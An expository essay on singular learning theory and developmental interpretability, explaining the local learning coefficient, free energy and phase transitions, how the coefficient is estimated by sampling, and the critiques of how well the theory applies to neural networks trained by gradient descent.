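# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability: how well tested they are as a lasting formal basis for AI alignment

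## The theory, the local learning coefficient and the standard of judgement

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, has developed it with his students and collaborators over more than two decades. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Developmental interpretability is a research program that applies SLT to neural networks while they train. Researchers estimate a number called the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many points during training and interpret a change in it as a sign that new structure is forming inside the network.

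The program belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. A large network has an enormous number of parameter settings with nearly the same low loss, and those settings can behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs. Levine (2026) retells the standard example in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to draw mathematicians into the field. An agent was trained on a video game in which the player must collect a coin, and the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, but nobody could tell the difference until the coin was moved. A theory that predicted which setting training would reach, or a measurement that showed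 which one it had reached, would help with cases like this. Singular learning theory is a candidate for both.

### Singular models and the Bayesian posterior

Each possible parameter setting of a model is a point in a space with one axis per parameter, and the loss is a height above each point. Each setting w gives a probability distribution over outputs. Statisticians call a model regular when different settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive in every direction. This matrix measures how quickly the model's predictions change as the parameters move away from a setting. If I is the matrix at w, a small step δ changes the predicted distribution by about ½·δᵀIδ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A model that fails either condition is singular.

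Linear regression with independent inputs is regular, because changing any coefficient changes the prediction. Neural networks fail both conditions for regularity. Many use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights leading into such a unit and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the Fisher information is zero in the direction of this rescaling.

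This particular freedom exists almost everywhere in parameter space. Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who did most to bring SLT to alignment research, called it boring in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 podcast interview with Filan. He is interested in freedom that varies from place to place. If all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading in can take any value without effect. Once the outgoing weights are nonzero, most of that freedom disappears. A setting that leaves the unit idle is therefore more degenerate than one that uses it, meaning that one can move its parameters in more directions without changing the loss.

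SLT describes Bayesian learning, which spreads weight over all parameter settings instead of picking one, as ordinary training does. The initial weights are called the prior. The learner multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that setting gave to the observed data, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior. After n samples, the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to prior(w)·exp(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those samples. Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss soon have a large effect. If one setting's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, its weight relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 samples and about 22,000 after 1,000.

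In a regular model, the posterior becomes bell-shaped around the best parameters and narrows as data arrive. A singular model's posterior can instead concentrate in one region of parameter space for a while and then, after a modest increase in the sample size n, move to a region where the model behaves qualitatively differently. Ordinary training follows a single noisy path by gradient descent, and nobody has proved that this path ends where the posterior concentrates.

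### The local learning coefficient

How much posterior weight a solution collects depends on its loss and also on how much room there is around it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put a number on the room by adapting one of Watanabe's global quantities to the neighbourhood of a single solution. Take a setting w* at a local minimum of the loss, where the loss is an average over the whole data distribution and not over a finite sample. Draw a small ball around w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings inside the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume follows a power law:

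V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC at w*. For some losses, the exact law also includes a power of log(1/ε) as a factor, which matters much less than the main term. The simplest example is the loss w1²w2².

Three small examples show how the exponent arises. If the loss is w1² + w2², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area π·ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the low-loss settings form a strip with width proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w1²w2⁴, it is zero along both axes, and close to the line w2 = 0 it rises only as the fourth power of w2. The low-loss area shrinks as the fourth root of ε, so λ = 1/4.

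Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so a lower coefficient means that more of the volume survives.

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume left after halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 50% |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | about 71% |
| w1⁴ + w2⁴ | 1/2 | about 71% |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | about 84% |

Halving the tolerance ten times, roughly a thousandfold cut, leaves the disc with about 0.1% of its area and the region around the two axes with about 18%. Lau and colleagues equivalently describe λ as the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an error that is already small.

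The LLC also behaves like a count of the parameters in use. Where the loss is quadratic in d independent directions, λ = d/2, so each direction contributes one half. A direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power contributes one quarter. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss near some minimum is a sum of eight squares. Its coefficient there is 4, compared with 5 for a minimum that uses all ten parameters.

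The LLC measures how the volume of low-loss parameters scales with the loss threshold ε. It is often mistaken for a measure of how flat the bottom of the landscape is, and the difference affects how one should test it. Replacing w1² + w2² by 100·w1² + 100·w2² makes the bowl far steeper and shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its former area, but the area is still proportional to ε, so λ is still 1. Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking in terms of "basin broadness" for this reason. Curvature is usually measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which coincides with the Fisher information where the model matches the true distribution. At the origin the Hessian is zero for both w1⁴ + w2⁴ and w1²w2⁴, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish them, although their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

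Another advantage of the LLC over curvature is that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network in the way described above does not change it. This rescaling preserves the network's outputs but alters its Hessian, and critics have used this against flatness measures. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters the LLC, because such a change multiplies small volumes only by bounded factors and so does not affect the exponent.

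In SLT, a lower LLC means that a solution is simpler for a particular model, not simpler in itself. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸·f1 + (1 − w⁸)·f2, where f1 is the identity function and f2 is a random lookup table. Any ordinary notion of simplicity ranks the identity function first. In this model, however, the identity function has a coefficient of 1/2 and the lookup table has 1/16, because w⁸ stays close to 0 over a wide range of w near 0. A Bayesian learner using the model would therefore lean toward the lookup table. Lau and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, and they suspect, but have not shown, that real networks are better behaved. The example matters for alignment because a learner that favors low LLC does not necessarily favor solutions that people would find simple, or that they intended.

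### Free energy and the switch between solutions

Take the total posterior weight of a neighbourhood, before rescaling, and call its negative logarithm the free energy. The posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. Watanabe's formula gives its size for large n:

free energy ≈ n·loss + λ·log n

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the loss is that of the best setting in the neighbourhood. The second term comes from the volume law. After n samples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much weight compared with the best setting. Their volume is about c·(1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant. In a regular model λ is d/2, so the second term becomes the classical penalty of ½·log n per parameter.

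The two terms grow at different speeds, so the favoured solution can change as the number of samples n increases. Suppose solution A has an LLC lower by 5 and solution B has a loss lower by 0.01. A's advantage is 5·log n and B's is 0.01·n. At n = 1,000 these are 34.5 and 10, so nearly all the weight is on A. They are equal near n = 4,170, at about 41.7. The weight shifts over a fairly narrow range, from odds of about 330 to 1 for A at 3,500 samples to more than 1,600 to 1 for B at 5,000. B stays ahead at larger n because a linear term outgrows a logarithm.

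These odds ignore the smaller terms of the expansion, a log log n term and a constant that includes the share of the prior lying in each neighbourhood. If the constants of the two solutions differed by 5, the switch would come more than 500 samples earlier or later. Murfet told Filan that the constant term was large enough to matter at the sample sizes his group used in the small model where they first looked for such switches.

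Researchers in the program call the switch a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics. A Bayesian learner that goes through a series of these transitions starts with crude solutions that leave many parameters unused, then moves to more accurate ones that use more. At each transition its loss falls and its LLC rises. Watanabe calls this the singular learning process, and developmental interpretability rests on the conjecture that networks go through something like it in ordinary training.

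### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. For small models, mathematicians find λ by algebraic geometry, a labour that Murfet described to Filan as roughly one doctoral student per model. For anything larger Lau and colleagues use sampling. They draw many parameter settings from a posterior that they have confined to the neighbourhood of the trained setting w*, and record how much higher the loss is, on average, than at w* itself:

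estimated LLC = nβ · (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

Here β is an inverse temperature, normally 1/log n. The formula works because the volume law determines the average excess loss of the sampled settings. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε grows as cε^λ, and the sampler weights each setting by exp(−nβ·loss), then the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). This average doesn't depend on the constant c, and so doesn't depend on the steepness. Multiplying it by nβ recovers λ. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000, so an LLC of 100 would correspond to an average rise in the loss of only about 0.0014.

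The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a variant of ordinary training. Each step moves the parameters downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back a little toward w*, and adds random noise. The noise spreads the samples out, and the downhill movement keeps them away from areas where the loss is higher. Each step takes about as much compute as a normal training step, so the method can be used on networks of practical size. Lau and colleagues checked its accuracy on networks whose true coefficients are known, but for most other networks the true value is unknown.

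A user has to choose several settings, and each affects the answer.

The higher the temperature (the smaller β), the further the sampler can move above the minimum loss and the wider the region it explores. Watanabe proved that at β = 1/log n the sampled loss matches the free energy to leading order. With a large dataset, that choice forces very small steps and very long runs, so Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the batch size. For a batch of 100, this lowers the multiplier nβ from the tens of thousands to about 22, so the sampler explores the loss landscape at a much coarser scale. Estimates made at different temperatures need not agree with each other or with the limit in the definition.

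Localization is the strength of the pull toward w*. If it is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution elsewhere, and the estimate may even be negative. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the gradient and keeps the sampler so close to w* that gently sloping directions add almost nothing, so the estimate reflects the pull more than the loss landscape. Lau and colleagues suggest values from 1 to 10 when a run goes wrong. Hoogland and colleagues used 100 or more for their language models, partly because they were measuring networks in mid-training, which have not reached the minimum that the definition requires. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the soft pull gives the same coefficient as a hard-edged ball.

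Chain length is the number of steps the sampler takes. The sampler starts at w*, where the loss is low, and needs time to spread, so a chain that stops early underestimates the LLC. In their tests, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain and averaged over the rest. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps for a language model, and 10 chains of 5,000 steps for a smaller network that performs regression. The step size interacts with chain length and, in the experience of Lau and colleagues, matters more than any other setting. Steps that are too small leave the sampler short of equilibrium, and steps that are too large make it diverge.

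All this leaves room for judgement, as the estimator's users know. Murfet said in 2024 that he trusted changes in the estimated LLC more than its absolute value, which was "most likely" wrong in language models.

### How the program arose

Watanabe published the learning coefficient in 2001 and a full treatment in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Neural networks were among his motives from the start, but for years the subject had few followers outside his own circle in Japan. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which he introduced in 2013 for comparing statistical models, was taken up more widely. Lau and colleagues list applications of it and related quantities from ecology to the spread of COVID-19. Their estimator is a localized version of the WBIC.

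Murfet came to the theory from algebraic geometry. He opened Watanabe's book, decided that it could not be right, and only later came back to it. With Susan Wei, a statistician then also at Melbourne, and his student Edmund Lau, he began to ask whether anyone could estimate the coefficient in large networks, and he expected the answer to be no. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then emailed him to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet replied that he saw no use for it there, but changed his mind as he read more. By the middle of 2023 he had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, in which one understands an organism by following the steps that built it.

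The first summit on SLT and alignment ran from June 19 to July 1, 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a week of tutorials, with a live stream from the Topos Institute, followed by a week of research talks. A written agenda for developmental interpretability appeared soon after. Its goals were to detect phase transitions in training, to work out what structure each one brings, and in the best case to stop a dangerous capability or a misaligned value while it was forming. Later that year Jesse Hoogland and others set up a research organization, Timaeus, to pursue the agenda. It merged into the institute Resolution in 2026. The founders knew that phase transitions occur in neural networks, but said their main doubt was how common they are and whether they make a good target for alignment work.

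By 2025 many people were using "developmental interpretability" for any study of how a network's internals change during training, and Hoogland proposed calling this broader work "interpretability-over-time". Such work applies any available interpretability tool to successive snapshots of a network. It predates Timaeus and doesn't require SLT. He reserved "developmental interpretability" for a method that replaces gradient descent with an idealized Bayesian learner, uses SLT to derive predictions and measuring instruments for that learner, and then checks whether they reveal anything about real training. This distinction affects what counts as evidence for SLT. Many groups have found by other methods that networks acquire structure in stages, and this finding supports SLT only where the theory helped produce it.

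### What would make the formalism last

Alignment research has produced many formal frameworks, and most have had little effect on how anyone trains or checks a network. Five properties seem to protect a framework from this outcome, but correct mathematics alone does not.

The central criterion is empirical contact, meaning that researchers can measure the formalism's main quantities on trained networks. Without such measurements, nobody can find out that the formalism is wrong, and disputes about it become matters of taste. Closeness to real training comes next, because a theorem about an idealized learner applies to an actual network only as far as its assumptions hold there, and the optimizers, losses and data used in practice are not the ones that are convenient to analyse.

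The formalism should also yield predictions that could have failed, because it is easy to invent explanations for bumps in a curve. Murfet conceded this when Filan pointed out that the stages his group had found were faintly visible in the ordinary loss curve. He said that without the other results, reading those bumps "would feel like tea leaf reading". The same suspicion applies to an LLC curve unless someone specifies in advance what the bumps should coincide with.

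A lasting method should offer something that simpler measures do not. Training already produces the loss curve, and standard software computes Hessian statistics. Hoogland and colleagues report that estimating the LLC across the training of one two-layer language model, with about 3 million parameters, took some 200 hours on a single high-end GPU. A method that needs that much computation and only confirms what simpler ones show will not survive for long. Outsiders should also take the method up. The people who invent a method know which settings make it work and have reasons to keep trying until it does, so a result from a group with no stake in the theory is worth more than another from its founders. WBIC has met this condition in statistics, which counts in favour of Watanabe's theory but shows nothing about neural networks.

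Superposition is an example of a formalism that has lasted. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of internal activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. Interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. They expressed the idea as a small network with an explicit loss, trained it, and found that the directions formed pentagons and other regular figures, depending on how rarely each concept appeared. The sparse autoencoder followed, a tool that tries to recover such directions from the activations of a full-sized model, and other researchers took it up. Four years later, Levine bases a large part of his survey on superposition, though he considers it an open question whether the autoencoder finds the features that a network uses or only a convenient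 description of its activations. So a formalism can last without having settled its main question. Researchers could train the small network, check the geometry and apply the autoencoder to networks that its inventors had never seen.

### Five predictions

The program depends on the following predictions being true, ordered from those closest to Watanabe's theorem to those that matter most for alignment.

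1. Training favours lower-LLC solutions among those of similar loss, and as it proceeds it moves toward lower loss and higher LLC. Both halves come from the free energy formula, and for a Bayesian learner with enough data the preference at equal loss is a theorem. For gradient descent it is a conjecture. The second half is also less exposed than it looks. Hoogland and colleagues found stretches of training in which the LLC fell, and they note that a fall in the LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy as well. They call a full account of those stretches an open problem. A theory that can accommodate movement in either direction gains less when the expected direction turns up.

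2. Changes in the LLC mark stages that match changes in structure and behaviour. A developmental stage is a stretch of training between two plateaus of the estimated LLC. If the theory is on the right track, the boundaries should fall where independent tests show the network acquiring a new skill or a new internal mechanism. Boundaries at arbitrary moments would count against it, and so would boundaries that anyone could have read off the loss.

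3. Measurements on one component reveal its role. This prediction answers an obvious difficulty with large networks, which learn many things at once. As Murfet put it to Filan, one part of a model may be memorizing the names of US presidents while another part reorganizes itself, and the total then shows no plateau. His proposal was to freeze every weight except those of a single component and estimate the LLC of that component alone. Researchers now call the result a refined LLC, and use the same name when they restrict the data to one kind. Components that do different jobs should show different curves.

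4. Data changes computed from the theory steer which structure forms. The LLC depends on the data distribution as well as on the network, so a change in the data shifts which solutions have the lower free energy. The instrument here is the susceptibility, the response of a component's sampled loss to a small change in the data. If researchers can compute that response beforehand, they can choose the change that encourages or suppresses a given structure. Correlations between curves cannot establish this. It takes an experiment in which the network comes out different, in the direction that the calculation gave.

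5. All this still holds, and adds to what curvature shows, in large pretrained models, those that developers have already trained on great quantities of text. Murfet was openly unsure in 2024. He thought there was a reasonable case that phases and phase transitions matter in very large models, but said that the question remained open, and he saw no near-term theoretical advance that would let anyone verify LLC estimates at that scale. He expected any transitions to be local, confined to some of the weights and some of the data, with changes that touch the whole model at once being rare. If he is right, a single LLC for an entire large model would show little, and the case for the program at that scale would depend on the component-level measurements.

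## What the theorems prove and where they stop

Watanabe's theorems give strong results for an exact Bayesian learner, which predicts by averaging over the whole posterior. Nobody trains such a learner in practice. Critics and supporters of singular learning theory disagree more about how much of the mathematics carries over to a network trained by gradient descent than about the mathematics itself.

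### What Watanabe proved

With its log log n term written out, the free energy formula is:

free energy ≈ n·loss + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n

The remainder stays bounded as n grows. The integer m is the multiplicity, which appears in the volume law through log(1/ε) raised to the power m − 1. When two regions have equal loss and equal λ, posterior mass slowly shifts toward the one with the higher m.

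A companion theorem gives the Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. As Levine states it, this error is about λ/n for large n, which for a regular model with d parameters is d/(2n). With 3 million parameters and ten million samples, a regular model would have an expected error of 0.15, while a singular model with a learning coefficient of 1,000 would have an expected error of 0.0001. Because the error depends on λ rather than the raw number of parameters, a very large model can in principle predict well.

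The proofs require that the samples be independent draws from one distribution and that the number of parameters stay fixed as n grows. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, names two more conditions. The loss must be real-analytic, meaning that near every point a power series reproduces it exactly, and the model must be able to represent the true distribution, which statisticians call realizability. Watanabe extended the theory to some unrealizable cases using a condition called relatively finite variance, which limits how noisy the comparison between two almost equally good parameter settings can be.

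### Losses that are not likelihoods, checkpoints that are not minima

The theorems apply when the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. Ordinary language-model pretraining meets this condition because its loss is the negative log-probability that the model gave to the next piece of text. Squared error also meets it if the network's output is treated as the mean of a normal distribution. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) did this in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, for a network trained to simulate colliding grains. Reinforcement learning fits less well because the agent maximizes reward and there is no likelihood. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the framework to that setting, which matters for alignment because developers now use reinforcement learning to finish training most of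 their large models.

Checkpoints, the snapshots that engineers save during training, cause more trouble, because they are seldom the minima that the definition of the LLC requires. The program's answer is to change the object of study. Hitchcock and colleagues call it the local Bayesian model of a checkpoint, and credit the proposal to Chen and colleagues (2023) and to Lau's group. They place a bell-shaped prior around the checkpoint w* and weight every nearby setting w by

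exp(−nβ·L(w) − ½γ·|w − w*|²)

where γ is the strength of the localization. This posterior exists whether or not w* is a minimum. Lehalleur and colleagues (2025) have argued more broadly that SLT can serve as a theoretical framework for deep learning, and this construction is what lets anyone apply it to a network halfway through training. It also has a precedent elsewhere. As *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers, points out, Bayesian deep learning often trains a network with a standard optimizer and then samples around the result to attach uncertainty to its predictions.

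As a result, the estimated LLC is no longer backed by a theorem. Suppose the loss rises as ½h·w² in some direction. That direction should contribute 1/2 to the coefficient, but under localization it contributes ½·nβh/(nβh + γ), which is near 1/2 only if nβh is much larger than γ. With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature h = 4.5 contributes about 1/4, which is what the exact definition gives for a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of w.

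Now suppose that the loss has gradient g and no curvature. The sampler moves downhill until the localization stops it, and the contribution to the estimate is −(nβ·g)²/γ, which is always negative. At the same settings, a gradient of length 1 lowers the estimate by about 4.8. An estimate from mid-training therefore mixes the effects of degeneracy and slope, in proportions that depend on γ. Murfet's advice to trust changes in the estimate more than its level works only if the slope's contribution stays fairly steady between checkpoints, which the theory does not guarantee.

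### From gradient descent to the posterior

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, can be connected with Bayesian learning by treating it as a sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the standard argument, which requires small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise whose covariance changes little across parameter space. Under these assumptions, the parameters move approximately like a particle in Langevin diffusion, and over a long run the settings they visit follow a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than under Bayes' rule. The temperature is proportional to the learning rate and falls as the batch grows. Full-batch gradient descent is the zero-temperature limit, where there is no sampling.

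Levine also cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. This relates these optimizers to Bayesian updating, but it doesn't establish how far from the posterior a particular training run will end.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that an earlier derivation of the sampler view assumed that every minimum is quadratic, which is false for neural networks. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material. An ordinary random walk takes four times as long to go twice as far, and network weights late in training spread more slowly than that. In the model, distance grows as t^(1/d), where d = 2λ/s and s, the spectral dimension, describes how much of the available volume SGD reaches over time. If λ is twice s, then d = 4, and going twice as far takes sixteen times as long.

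From this they derive that SGD settles, within a region, into a tempered posterior that gives extra weight to settings an optimizer can easily reach, and they report supporting experiments. The derivation assumes large batches and a diffusion rate that is roughly constant across the region, which in their model means a constant LLC. They expect this constancy to hold away from phase transitions. The result therefore covers the stretches between transitions, whereas the program's central claim is about movement between regions with different LLCs.

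Larsson's paper comes closer to that claim. A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory*, a sceptical online essay, had objected that he could see why SGD would find broad basins but saw no mechanism to draw it to the points where low-loss valleys cross. Larsson offers a candidate mechanism. He studies gradient descent with equal noise in every direction, in the limit of small learning rates. Starting from a setting with zero loss, he asks how the parameters drift among settings that all fit the data perfectly.

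The loss w1²w2⁴, which is zero on both axes, illustrates the result. Its coefficient is 1/2 on the axis w1 = 0 and 1/4 on the axis w2 = 0. In Larsson's heuristic calculation for losses of this form, a particle starting on the axis with coefficient 1/2 is pulled toward the crossing with a force that grows as the inverse of its distance. It reaches the crossing, moves onto the axis with coefficient 1/4 and stays there forever. The loss is practically zero throughout, so this move would not be visible in a loss curve. He finds the same bias toward more degenerate sets in the general case.

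Larsson identifies the limiting motion on each set but does not prove that the real process converges to it or show how the pieces join together. His method requires an analytic loss and noise of equal strength in every direction, while the noise in SGD depends on the curvature. It also concerns the loss on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's theorems are about the loss over the whole distribution as samples accumulate. Larsson leaves the connection between the two open.

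Using the free energy formula to describe training means treating more steps as more data, by analogy. In the formula, n is the number of samples, but in a training run the dataset is usually fixed and the number of steps grows. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog post, adds that developers stop training after finitely many steps, often when large models are still far from saturation, whereas SLT's mathematics is tractable because it assumes equilibrium at the minima.

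### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Even a network that sampled perfectly from the posterior would raise a further question, which Joar Skalse put in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) about six months after attending the summit on SLT and alignment. Skalse had worked on why neural networks generalize, that is, why they do well on data they have not seen. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, could fit the images in countless ways that would fail on new ones, and yet training finds a way that works. Popular expositions of SLT had suggested an answer: the posterior prefers low coefficients, low coefficients mean simple functions, and simple functions generalize. Skalse attacked the middle step with a learner that has 15 parameters:

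f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2θ3·x³ + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

If a learner sees only the data point x = 1, y = 1, the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Most people would guess the constant. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the learner prefers the most complicated of the five. He concluded that the generalization theorem is "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". It guarantees good predictions relative to the learner's built-in prior, which helps only if that prior matches the problems people actually face.

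Skalse corrected the example twice after comments from readers, and the corrected version still doesn't quite work as he described it. If all the data lie at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five polynomial coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every solution. If the data instead cover at least five values of x, the loss determines each coefficient separately. Each coefficient then adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is one parameter or a product of five, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Larsson's paper has the same pattern in two variables. When both factors have the same power, the point where the lines cross has the same λ as the lines themselves, and only the multiplicity is higher.

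In Skalse's model the multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, while λ is the same for both. The learner therefore favors x⁴, but by a factor that grows like the fourth power of a logarithm. His point still stands, because in Lau and colleagues' w⁸ model the more complicated function has the lower λ.

Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to a different step, Skalse's claim that SLT abstracts away from the prior and from the map that takes parameters to functions. Foré replied that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map, and that λ/n is a real result about generalization for Bayesian learners. Foré is right that the map determines λ. But Skalse also has a point, because the general theorems take the map as given and don't show which functions have a low λ under a neural network's map.

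In the discussion under the essay, Murfet replied that the LLC is relative to a particular model, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function, which does not depend on any learner. He said one can certainly build a learner for which an intuitively simple function has a high LLC. He then split the puzzle of generalization into two parts.

Overparameterized models can generalize even though they have far more parameters than the data seem to justify, and the classical penalty on each parameter should rule them out. Murfet thought that SLT came close to explaining why, but he listed three questions that remained open: whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice, how Bayesian generalization error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether technical conditions such as relatively finite variance hold in the cases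 people care about.

Murfet conceded that SLT had not explained why neural networks, among all overparameterized models, generalize well on the data that people give them. An explanation would need some result specific to neural networks, and SLT had only a few: older results on the learning coefficients of networks with tanh units, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's work on deep linear networks, whose coefficient stays bounded however many layers they have. Murfet called these far from a resolution. Nobody knew what separates neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

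He did claim that the theory reduces the specific puzzle to a sharper one. If one draws a single setting from the posterior, as a rough stand-in for a trained network, its expected error is

L0 + (λ + ν)/n

where L0 is roughly the loss of the best setting and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity from Watanabe's theory. One can then ask why neural networks on natural data have low values of L0, λ and ν. Murfet said that he didn't know much about the answer.

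Skalse wrote that Murfet had stated his criticism better than he had, and he later added a note to the essay pointing readers to that comment. Neither thought they differed on any technical claim. Murfet said that people at the summit had come away believing the specific puzzle was solved, and he accepted that the program's expository writing had not done enough to prevent this misunderstanding. Murfet now saw the value of SLT in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that the theory might do well there. Skalse also called his own polynomial pathological and thought that low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in real neural networks.

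The remaining disagreement was over where to look for an explanation of generalization. Skalse wanted to study the map from parameters to functions directly. He argued that in neural networks simple functions occupy exponentially more of parameter space than complex ones, that SGD picks almost at random among the parameter settings that fit the data, and that these claims explain generalization without any algebraic geometry. A commenter pointed out that very complicated functions take up little of the parameter space of any learner with a short description, including polynomial models, so this explanation doesn't single out neural networks either.

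Supporters of SLT offered two good reasons to expect λ to correlate with simplicity in networks, though they fall well short of a theorem. First, when a network with four hidden units learns from data generated by a network with three, its solutions can leave one unit idle, and the extra freedom this brings lowers λ. Second, a ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces, and when two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these free joints.

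Skalse and Murfet also disagreed about the size of the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. Unexpectedly, Skalse, the critic, thought it was smaller. He judged the two to be empirically similar, so he did not consider the gap a serious problem.

### Finite data and exact singularities

Murfet and Skalse both worried about the infinite-data limit. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published experiments with LLC estimates, focused on it in a later essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts Watanabe's theorems and the Bayesian learner as a model of training, but objects that the formula may still describe real networks badly.

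Half of the objection concerns dimension. The theorems hold the number of parameters fixed and let the data grow, so the neglected terms eventually stop mattering. But in a large network they may matter at any dataset size anyone will use. If two solutions have 1,000 parameters each and one sits in a neighbourhood twice as wide in every direction, their shares of the prior differ by a factor of 2^1000, so their constant terms differ by about 693. At a million samples log n is only 13.8, so the coefficients of log n would have to differ by about 50 to cancel this. Vaintrob estimates that, in the worst case, the required number of samples grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count. An argument from the theorem's truth is therefore "true but boring" for realistic models.

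Because the LLC is a limit, it depends on the exact shape of the loss at the minimum. Adding 0.001·w² to the loss w⁴ changes it by at most 0.001 for w between −1 and 1, but raises the LLC from 1/4 to 1/2. Almost any small change to the loss removes degeneracy in this way, and only the freedoms that the architecture guarantees, such as rescaling ReLU weights, are sure to remain. A network that approximates an ideal algorithm with small errors therefore has a nearly regular loss in the strict limit.

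The kinks in ReLU networks cause a related problem, because a smooth function can approximate a kinked one arbitrarily closely and still have a different exponent. Skalse gives the example of a loss equal to the smaller of |x| and |y|. A random walk on that landscape spends most of its time far from the origin, where the lines of zero loss cross, but a smooth analytic approximation would be flatter at the origin and could trap the walk.

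Vaintrob admits that worst cases often don't occur, so he offers two systems where he thinks the approximation breaks. One is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, with a squared-error loss. Other researchers had analysed it with mean field theory, a method from physics that treats the neurons as many independent draws from one distribution, and had confirmed the predictions by experiment. The leading term of the network's free energy comes from the spread of that distribution, not from the neighbourhood of any singular point. This term is a numerical integral, whereas an LLC is always a rational number.

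The other system learns to write a fixed matrix as a product of two smaller ones, a method also used to compress network layers. Exact Bayesian formulas exist for it. SLT gives a nontrivial answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along each independent direction, are exactly zero, and if n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In measured weight matrices, however, the i-th singular value falls off roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap at which to cut off the tail. At α = 0.4, the thousandth value is 0.063 of the first and the two-thousandth is 0.048. Vaintrob reports that if one sets the tail to zero anyway, the SLT formula does not even give the right power law for the growth of the true free energy. He calls this case particularly damning, but he only sketches the calculation and says that a more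 careful version is to follow.

Murfet had already answered the finite-data half of the objection under Skalse's essay, saying that the validity of an asymptotic formula "is an empirical question". He had been pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked at fairly small n in a toy model, but he left open whether it would help with large models at the dataset sizes that developers use. His answer is fair for the toy model, but it doesn't address the point about exactness.

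The example of w⁴ + 0.001·w² suggests a partial answer to that point. At ten thousand samples the quadratic term is still too small to matter, and the posterior behaves as if the coefficient were about 1/4. The switch to 1/2 comes at around a million samples. An estimator that works at a coarse scale would give the coefficient that governs the learner's behaviour at that scale, which is arguably the useful one. But the estimate then depends on the chosen resolution, and the theorem about the limit no longer explains why the estimator works.

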